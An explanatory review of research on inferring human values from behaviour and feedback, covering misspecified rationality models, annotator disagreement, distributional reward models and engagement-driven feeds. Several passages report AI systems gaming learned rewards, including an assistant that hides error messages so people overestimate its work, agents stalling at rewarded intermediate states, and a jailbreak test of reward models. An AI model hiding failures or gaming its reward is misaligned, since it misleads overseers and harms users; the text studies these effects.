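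Under this definition, noisy rationality tolerates only people who behave as the model would predict for someone with slightly different values. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly assumes that some nearby reward function explains what imperfect demonstrators do. Real mistakes may not fit this assumption. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then looked for the combination of rewards, randomness and discount rate that would best explain them if the driver had noticed everything. Even the best combination failed to capture how the driver behaved.

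### Small errors that reverse the answer

Skalse and Abate prove that noisy rationality is not robust to small changes in the observed behaviour. Their theorem covers every continuous model, meaning one in which small changes in reward lead to small changes in behaviour. If β is 1, the mother orders pizza 50.25% of the time when it is worth 0.01 more to her than cooking, and 49.75% of the time when it is worth 0.01 less. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the learner's conclusion. Excluding reward functions with very small numbers doesn't help, because potential shaping can make the numbers large without changing behaviour.

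The pizza example is less alarming than the theorem, because someone who orders pizza 50.25% of the time may hardly care whether they get it, and then a wrong conclusion does them little harm. It would harm them a lot if they cared strongly but chose erratically, and behaviour alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The result about discount rates is more troubling, because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Suppose a person's daily discount rate is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98. A plan that gains 99 points today and loses 100 tomorrow is worth nothing to the person, because 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. The person's behaviour therefore doesn't show whether their reward function contains such a pair of rewards. But at the learner's rate, the plan is worth 99 − 0.98 × 100 = 1, and a plan a thousand times larger is worth 1,000, which could outweigh everything else the person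 cares about. Halving the gap between the rates doesn't remove the problem, because a pair of rewards twice as large does the same damage.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The inferred reward function can therefore be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function.

The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate's example is a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes a person straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose one person gets 1 point for each of these moves, while another loses 1 for going straight and gets 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1 point per step, so they behave identically. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first wants to go right and the second doesn't.

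Noisy rationality is fully robust to one error, a wrong β. A wrong β only stretches or shrinks the rewards, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also notes. The assistant would still rank the mother's dinners correctly, but it could make a mistake when weighing her liking for pizza against her husband's dislike of it.

### What each side has shown

The two sets of theorems are compatible. Skalse and Abate let the learner consider every possible reward function, including those with huge rewards that cancel out. In Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues' learner considered 32 positions for a landing pad. None of the resulting reward functions reverses another or combines a gain of 99,000 with a loss of 100,000.

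Skalse and Abate accept that a shorter list of candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as it includes the true one. They also describe their analysis as a worst case, in which one bad pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail even if inference would go well for most others. They show that the standard models have no general guarantee, while Hong and colleagues show that errors in the inferred reward stay in proportion to errors in the model of people in a few tasks where the designers already knew almost everything about the goal.

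The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a designer can rule out in advance. With a pilot and a landing pad, the designer can rule out nearly everything. Nobody can write a short list of candidates for a family's values and be sure that it includes the right one, so Skalse and Abate's warning matters more in that case. Neither paper measured how often large errors occur when a learner infers the values of real people.

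### Irrational people can be easier to read

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much it helps to know which mistakes a person makes. They simulated people because experimenters don't know a real person's true reward function and so can't check the answer. The simulated people had eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In 20 small random environments, seven of the eight kinds could make a person's values *easier* to infer than those of a perfectly rational person, provided the learner knew the kind and its strength. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

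A driving simulation shows why. The learner had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward function they had, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, and the others merged. Watching these short-sighted drivers gave the learner about as much information as ruling out two of the four candidates would.

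The benefit disappears when the learner has the wrong model. In another environment, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't looked far enough ahead to see a bigger one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much bigger. When Chan and colleagues made this assumption about all their irrational people, the learner's inferences were so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess.

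An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. A learner given the kind of irrationality but not its strength usually still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong version of short-sightedness helped, such as a steep discount rate for someone who looks only a few steps ahead. These simulations support Hong and colleagues' view that better models are worth having. They also suggest that noisy rationality, the usual default, can be seriously wrong.

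### Means mistaken for ends

Some errors come from treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with Alice, whose assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. De Font-Reaulx makes the same point with Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination that a learner might think she wants for its own sake.

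Marklund and colleagues show that this confusion can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even though it might seem that a system rewarded for intermediate steps should follow the path a person would take. Their model has three states, which we can picture as places on a climber's route. In the village, the reward is 0 a day. Each day there is a small probability ε that the weather allows the climber to go up to a freezing camp, where the reward is −1. The next day the climber can stay in the camp or go on to the summit, where the reward is M. From the summit, the climber always returns to the village.

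Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/50. A full cycle takes 52 days on average: 50 in the village, one in the camp and one on the summit. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 points, or about 0.37 a day, which is the best the climber can do. Now suppose an assistant learns the rewards correctly except that it gives the camp 1 instead of −1, because climbers always seem pleased to get there:

| What the climber does | Learned reward per day | True reward per day |
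|---|---|---|
| Keeps going for the summit | 21/52 ≈ 0.40 | 19/52 ≈ 0.37 |
| Stays in the camp | 1 | −1 |
| Stays in the village | 0 | 0 |

The best plan under the learned rewards is to stay in the camp forever, which is the worst plan under the true rewards. The camp's learned reward doesn't even need to reach 1 for staying to look better; it only needs to exceed 20/51, or about 0.39. If the weather cleared only one day in 500, anything above 0.04 would be enough.

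Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it takes the extra reward back when progress is lost, so the system gains nothing by standing still. The learned reward for being at the camp, by contrast, repeats every day. Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable to this problem. The real goal must be one the system cannot reach often, and the system must be able to remain in a promising but unpleasant state.

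They also show how ordinary training could produce the error. When people compare two short clips, they may consider what is likely to happen next as well as what they see. A clip that ends in the camp looks better than one that ends in the village, because the camp is a day from the summit. The standard method of learning from comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues used, assumes that people judge only the rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from the same starting point, and there are enough of them, the learned reward for each state equals its long-run prospects plus a constant. In the climber's case, if the learned reward for the village is set to 0, it is about 18.3 for the camp and 19.6 for the summit. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of actual reward and long-run prospects.

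Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which something similar happened in a real system. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward favoured the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

A more serious, hypothetical case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists start by asking patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then gradually extend the time. A system that had learned to value these short successes might repeat them forever, because it would get no further reward from a patient who recovered and no longer needed it.

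Marklund and colleagues' main theorem covers only the three-state model, and they say their definition of the confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. But the example still matters for the dispute about sensitivity, because a 2-point error in one number, on a scale where the goal was worth 20, led the learner to rank the best plan worst and the worst plan best. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments magnify small errors in this way, and they measured distances between rewards partly because they couldn't guarantee performance in an unknown environment. The climber's mountain is such an environment, and the example doesn't depend on a contrived person.

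### People who are still finding out what they like

The standard models also assume that people already know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a system that has to recommend films by watching a viewer who is still exploring different genres. If the system only has to suggest good films, it can do this easily by suggesting whatever genre the viewer chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total shortfall of its suggestions is at most one point more than the viewer's own.

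As with the chess player who is still improving, this shows the viewer's favourite genre but not how the alternatives compare, which matters on a night when the favourite isn't available.

The paper reaches a stronger result by assuming that the viewer follows the noisy-rationality formula and that their estimate of how much they like each genre approaches the truth. The system counts the viewer's choices so far, treats the proportions as probabilities and works out the rewards that would produce them. Suppose the viewer divides the first 20 films equally between thrillers and comedies, then settles into choosing thrillers 90% of the time. If β is 1, thrillers are truly worth about 2.2 points more than comedies. After 40 films, 70% have been thrillers, and the system infers a gap of only 0.8. As the first 20 films become a smaller share of the record, the inferred gap rises to 1.8 after 200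 films and 2.1 after 1,000.

The paper proves that under these assumptions the system's average error shrinks towards zero, although the guarantee is weak for genres the viewer rarely chooses. Hong and colleagues tested a related case with Lunar Lander pilots who hadn't finished training, and found that the error in the inferred landing position stayed in proportion to the pilots' distance from expert behaviour. In both cases the person has a fixed goal, and learning only makes them better at reaching it. If watching thrillers creates a taste for them, however, the early choices were not mistakes, and there is no single reward function for the system to find.

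## What does the record of a choice leave out?

Even a learner with a perfect model of a mother would misread her pizza order if the record didn't mention that her oven was broken. A record can also leave out what options people had, what they knew, who they were, and how they were asked.

### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. This error is *choice set misspecification*, in which the learner is wrong about the options the person was choosing from.

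Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the shopper values the cheap packet 2 points more than the flashy one or 2 points less. If β is 1, the noisy-rationality formula gives a 12% chance of buying the flashy packet in the first case and 88% in the second. After one purchase of the flashy packet, the robot is 88% confident that the shopper prefers it, and after three it is 99.8% confident. If the robot knew that the shopper had seen only the flashy packet, it would stay at 50%.

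Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error in four simulated grid worlds containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and a robot inferred the person's rewards while assuming a different set of routes. The loss is how much worse the robot then did than one that knew the right set, so a negative loss means the error helped. The table illustrates each kind of error with a commuter who only wants a short journey, next to the average loss in the grid worlds:

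| What the commuter can choose | What they take | What the learner thinks they could choose | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train (20 min), tram (30), bus (50) | Train | Train, bus | 0.04 |
| Train, bus | Train | Train, tram, bus | −0.04 |
| Train, tram | Train | Train, bus | −0.001 |
| Bus (50), slow bus (60) | Bus | Train, bus, slow bus | 0.23 |
| Bus, slow bus | Bus | Train, tram, bus | 2.06 |

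The errors in the first three rows do little harm on average, because the commuter has the best option and takes it. For the first two rows, Freedman and colleagues prove that the losses cancel out if either set is equally likely to be the commuter's or the learner's, because swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain. But this is an average over random errors, and a real system may make the same error every day.

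The error in the last row can be catastrophic. The commuter takes the longest journey on the learner's list, so the learner infers that they like long journeys, when in fact they dislike them. In the fourth row, the learner's data at least include an even longer journey that the commuter turned down. The typical loss was zero for every kind of error, but the worst case in the last group was a loss of 24.7.

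Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. Doing so makes the second row more likely and the last less likely. The peanut shopper is an exception because they noticed only one packet, so adding a better one to the robot's list is enough to reverse the conclusion. The experiments also used randomly chosen sets of routes, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In one further test, the simulated person had a plausible bias and considered only routes that end at the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had rejected a lava-free route ending elsewhere, and it lost 0.67 as a result.

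### What the person knew

Someone who walks to a closed restaurant may think it is open, or may just enjoy the walk. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) tries to infer preferences, beliefs and biases together from people's routes through a small simulated world. Like human judges, its algorithm attributed odd routes to false beliefs or strong temptations instead of random error. But a handful of actions often fitted more than one set of preferences.

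Missing knowledge does more damage when an AI system can influence what its judges see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 5 and a failed one −5. A person who sees no errors and is 90% sure that the installation worked will value it at 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4. A failed installation is therefore scored −5 if the errors are visible and 4 if the assistant hides them, so training on this person's judgements rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

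Lang and colleagues prove that when training on such feedback doesn't produce the best behaviour, the system makes people overestimate its results, gets worse results in order to make a better impression, or does both. Developers could correct for this if they knew exactly what people believe when they see each log. Even then, the feedback sometimes fits several different goals. *RLHS* (2025) suggests showing people a simulation of what happened next before asking for their judgement, so that they rely less on predictions the system may have influenced. This can only help to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

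### Who the person was

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The omission is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students may not find out how to pay for college.

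Suppose one answer mentions a grant and another leaves it out. Leaving it out makes three students in four better off by 1 and the fourth, who is poorer, worse off by 10. The answer without the grant wins 75% of comparisons, but its average effect is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75. A reward model trained on these comparisons scores it about 1.1 points higher than the answer with the grant, and would give it the same score if the poorer students lost 1,000.

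Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning when people compare it with the other options. Assuming every pair is equally likely to come up, training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank options by win rate, regardless of how much anyone gains or loses.

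Borda count isn't the same as majority rule either. In this example, 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want detail:

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Detailed | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Rambling | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The short answer has the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But the detailed answer gets the top score, because everyone prefers it to the rambling one. If the developer removes the rambling answer from the comparisons, the short answer comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that voting theorists already knew Borda count could fail to pick an option that beats every other head to head. They also knew that it can give voters, and hence annotators, a reason to misreport their preferences.

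A better algorithm can't fully solve this. If the poorer students lost 1 instead of 10, the average effect of leaving out the grant would be +0.5, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. People could state how much they gain or lose, but their answers would have to be on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that average benefit is not always a safe goal, because it can favour a small group with extreme preferences.

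### Learning a spread of scores

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. If A's mean is 2 points higher than B's and both spreads are 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 92% of the time. If A's spread is 3 and B's stays at 1, the figure falls to 74%. In this model, a close vote can therefore result from disagreement about A, even when A's mean is well above B's.

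Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half the comparisons, annotators had picked the more helpful response, and for the other half the less harmful one. The reward models couldn't see which instruction applied. The researchers then used *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, such as a request for an encyclopaedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

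| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators on which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the ordinary one when it scored each response by the mean. The improvement came from scoring each response by the low end of its range, the level the response has a 99% chance of exceeding. This penalised answers that were helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. These results are for reward models, which the researchers did not use to train a chatbot.

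For the college chatbot, the company could see from a wide range of scores that users disagree about leaving out the grant. It still couldn't tell whether the minority loses 1 or 10, because the comparisons are the same in both cases. Using the low end of the range would also let a very small group veto an answer.

Gârbacea (2026) goes further in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that models should learn what each user prefers. A few thousand annotators, mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, currently stand in for billions of users. A personalised chatbot could mention the grant to those who need it, though Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate.

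### Preferences people make up on the spot

Both remedies assume that annotators have preferences to record. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. Survey researchers have found *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no opinion, for decades. Psychologists have also studied *constructed preferences*, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

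Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, an existing collection of ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once and changed the score by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

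The researchers chose the 44 cases because the scores had changed, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are. In a broader check of 683 pairs of very similar prompts, each pair rated by the same person, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of pairs.

Wording also mattered in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. Most people's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

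These inconsistencies would average out over many annotators if they were random, but the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of annotators therefore matters, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better, since someone who rates almost everything 100 is very consistent too. It is not yet known whether such filtering improves reward models.

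Asking people to explain their choices may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then justified some of their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants didn't point out the swap in 91% of these cases. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

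The page showed only one response, so the task partly tested memory. Participants also sometimes gave justifications that matched their original choice, even though they reported nothing wrong. The study is therefore stronger evidence that explanations are a poor check on choices than that the choices were arbitrary.

### When several answers are acceptable

A choice between two answers can also hide that someone would accept both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of when Malaysia became independent as an example. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. An annotator who has to pick one answer can't record that both are reasonable.

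Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants.

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The more useful finding is that participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time, which a forced choice would not have recorded. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. One trained on comparisons could give two good answers similar scores, but it could give two unacceptable answers the same scores, so the scores would show only that the two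 answers were about equally good.

### What an even split means

Suppose that half the annotators choose answer A and half choose B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three situations that would produce this result:

| Source of the even split | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | People decline to choose, if allowed | Sensible response |
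|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% | Average the answers |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% | Personalise |
| Nobody prefers either | 50% | 50% | 100% | Ask for more information |

Ordinary comparison data contain one anonymous answer per person, so a developer can learn only the overall split from them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no analysis of such data can distinguish between situations that produce the same split. For any two such situations, any test will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

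Better data can distinguish the three situations, but a developer needs two kinds. Asking the same person twice identifies the second situation, because people with stable preferences repeat their answers. Letting people decline to choose identifies the third. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also argue that two-way comparisons are not enough when annotators' preferences differ, and recommend three-way ones.

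Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data that matched their assumptions, including that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a passing whim look like a stable preference. Even truly stable disagreement may not be about values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

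### When averaging works

Many judgements are easier than these. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that averaging works reasonably well when annotators understand the question the same way, already have stable views, and can express them through the interface. They think many tasks meet these conditions, particularly when one response is clearly better. The backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot is a good example, since people largely agree on what a backflip looks like.

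Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently, comparisons normally rank the options by average benefit. Annotators who misjudge every answer by a random amount would meet this condition. The college chatbot example doesn't, because leaving out the grant harms one particular group.

Wu also found that a reward model kept most of what it had learned when the labels were reversed on the 30% of pairs with the clearest differences, but lost nearly all of it when they were reversed on the 30% with the smallest differences. People are also most likely to construct a preference on the spot when the choice is close. Developers could find out which of their questions lead people to do this by asking some of them twice, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated questions would be informative.

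## What happens when clicks are read as values?

People who compare chatbot answers are knowingly giving their opinion, but people scrolling through a social media feed rarely do, so the platform infers what they want from their behaviour. *Recommendation systems*, which choose the posts, videos or films each user sees, are the longest-running large-scale attempt to learn what people want in this way. Netflix at first relied on customers' ratings of DVDs. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) reports that the company then found that behaviour served its business better, and turned to how people used the service and whether they kept subscribing.

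### How engagement becomes a target

*Engagement* is anything a user does with a post that the platform can count, such as liking it, replying to it or lingering over it. A typical feed predicts how likely the user is to take each action, multiplies each probability by a weight, and shows the posts with the highest totals:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Twitter published part of its ranking system in 2023. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that the system counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as 75. The system gave a furious reply the same weight as a friendly one. Suppose a retweet is worth 1 point, and consider only likes and ordinary replies. A friend's holiday photo, with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, scores 0.13. An insulting post about the user's favourite politician, with a 1%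 chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.82.

X, formerly Twitter, still ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted engagements. The weights amount to a behavioural model in which people want more of whatever they respond to.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform could get bad results even if it cared only about its users' happiness and not about advertising. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been the right decision.

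In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self decides whether to open the platform at all, and leaves when it has had enough, unless the impulsive self keeps going. Two formulas describe an average visit:

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, q is the probability that the reflective self still wants more, and p is the probability that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants. The second covers the overrun, when the user gives up W for each item and gets nothing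 in return.

In this example, v is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More satisfying | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it makes its content steadily more moreish, visits grow from five items to ten and then stop, because the reflective self expects to lose by opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit, because visits keep getting longer until the benefit falls to zero, the point beyond which the user quits.

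Moreish items can also be more enjoyable. If v rises from 2 to 2 + 0.8p, the benefit is greatest, at 6, when p is 0.5. Up to that point, longer visits mean happier users. As p rises further, visits continue to lengthen, to almost 14 items, while the benefit falls to zero.

The model explains how use can rise while satisfaction falls, but not how often this happens. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. The model also contains a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong describes, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. But someone who meant to stop after one comedy video and watched six may think afterwards that the evening was well spent.

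### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether a real feed showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who gave 1,730 responses because some took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

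The algorithm's posts were angrier than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. A standard deviation here measures how much the newest-first feeds varied from person to person. Posts that attacked the author's political opponents made up 11.6% of the algorithm's selection and 8.5% of the newest posts. The algorithm's posts made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, and readers thought worse of their own political opponents after seeing them. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm would make people happier and less angry, since a platform wants its users to return.

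Participants liked the algorithm's posts slightly more overall than those in a feed showing the newest posts first, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political posts less, by 0.18. These differences are small. If "no" counts as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the average for political posts was 0.52 in the newest-first feed and 0.47 in the algorithm's, so people still said yes to the algorithm's political posts much more often than no. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so anyone who judged the two feeds by time spent would have concluded that the algorithm was better and missed that its choice of political posts was slightly worse.

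The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each survey covered only about 20 posts. The newest-first feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

### Side effects of giving people what they ask for

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts, made up of the ten each person most wanted to see. It was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. However, almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as before. A feed built this way might be more pleasant but more one-sided.

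When posts had the same rating, the researchers tried favouring those that didn't attack political opponents, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the number of posts from the reader's own side. But this preference came from the researchers, not from the participants' ratings. It is also unclear how a stated-preference feed would work with millions of posts to choose from. Readers might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but there may have been few of these among 20 posts, about half of which the algorithm had chosen for engagement.

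### Angry replies and newer experiments

According to a later study, the algorithm seems to have misread replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values in autumn 2024 and collected their feeds. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, while posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people used them to engage with posts they disagreed with.

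The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that replies caused the mismatch. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, similarly said that angry replies had caused people to see more of the same content. Bier said X had since made predicted replies count 15 times more when the post came from a friend, and that this had reduced "ragebait" roughly tenfold. If Bier is right, X corrected much of the error by interpreting one kind of behaviour differently, without asking users anything.

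Experiments that randomly assign people to feeds give stronger evidence about causes. William Brady and colleagues ran one with 2,000 Bluesky users in the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that an engagement-based feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a newest-first feed before the election, and almost 80% more after it. A third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who posted very often. After the election, people with this third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed. Yet the engagement-based feed made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared, so a platform that counted only these actions could have missed the difference in enjoyment.

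In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being. It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative and led some of them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was switched off. The algorithm had therefore influenced their lists of followed accounts, which could easily be read as records of deliberate choices.

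Feeds designed by researchers don't always please people either. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings, most of them meant to reduce political hostility, on 9,386 people over six months. Hostility between supporters of different parties fell slightly. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't change. So neither time spent nor the researchers' idea of a better feed was a good guide to satisfaction.

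### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong used a simulation to ask what happens when a recommender learns about people's biases as well as their values. Each simulated user receives one video a day, chosen from 1,000. Five features of a video relate to what the user values, such as its genre and story, and five relate to tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. Two formulas determine the outcome:

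P(watches to the end) = e^(−A − B)

Benefit = 10 − 100 × A

A is the squared distance between the video and the user's values, and B is the squared distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. A benefit of 0 means that watching is as good for the user as doing something else. Suppose one video has an A of 0.07 and a B of 0.70. The user has a 46% chance of finishing it, and its benefit is 3 points. A second video has an A of 0.12 and a B of 0.14. The user has a 77% chance of finishing it, but its benefit is -2 points. A system designed to get people to finish videos will choose the second.

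The averages for 150 simulated users followed the same pattern. When a system used information about both users' values and their weaknesses to aim for completed views, users finished 77% of its videos, with an average benefit of about −2.4. When a system chose the video each user would value most, users finished about 46%, with an average benefit of about +3.

Two other systems also had completed views as their goal, but one was initially given information about only the user's values and the other about only the user's weaknesses. They were equally good at getting people to finish videos. The system given weaknesses did more harm at first, while the one given values became more harmful over time as it learned the user's weaknesses from what they watched. Information about people's values was not enough to protect them, because the system's goal was still completed views.

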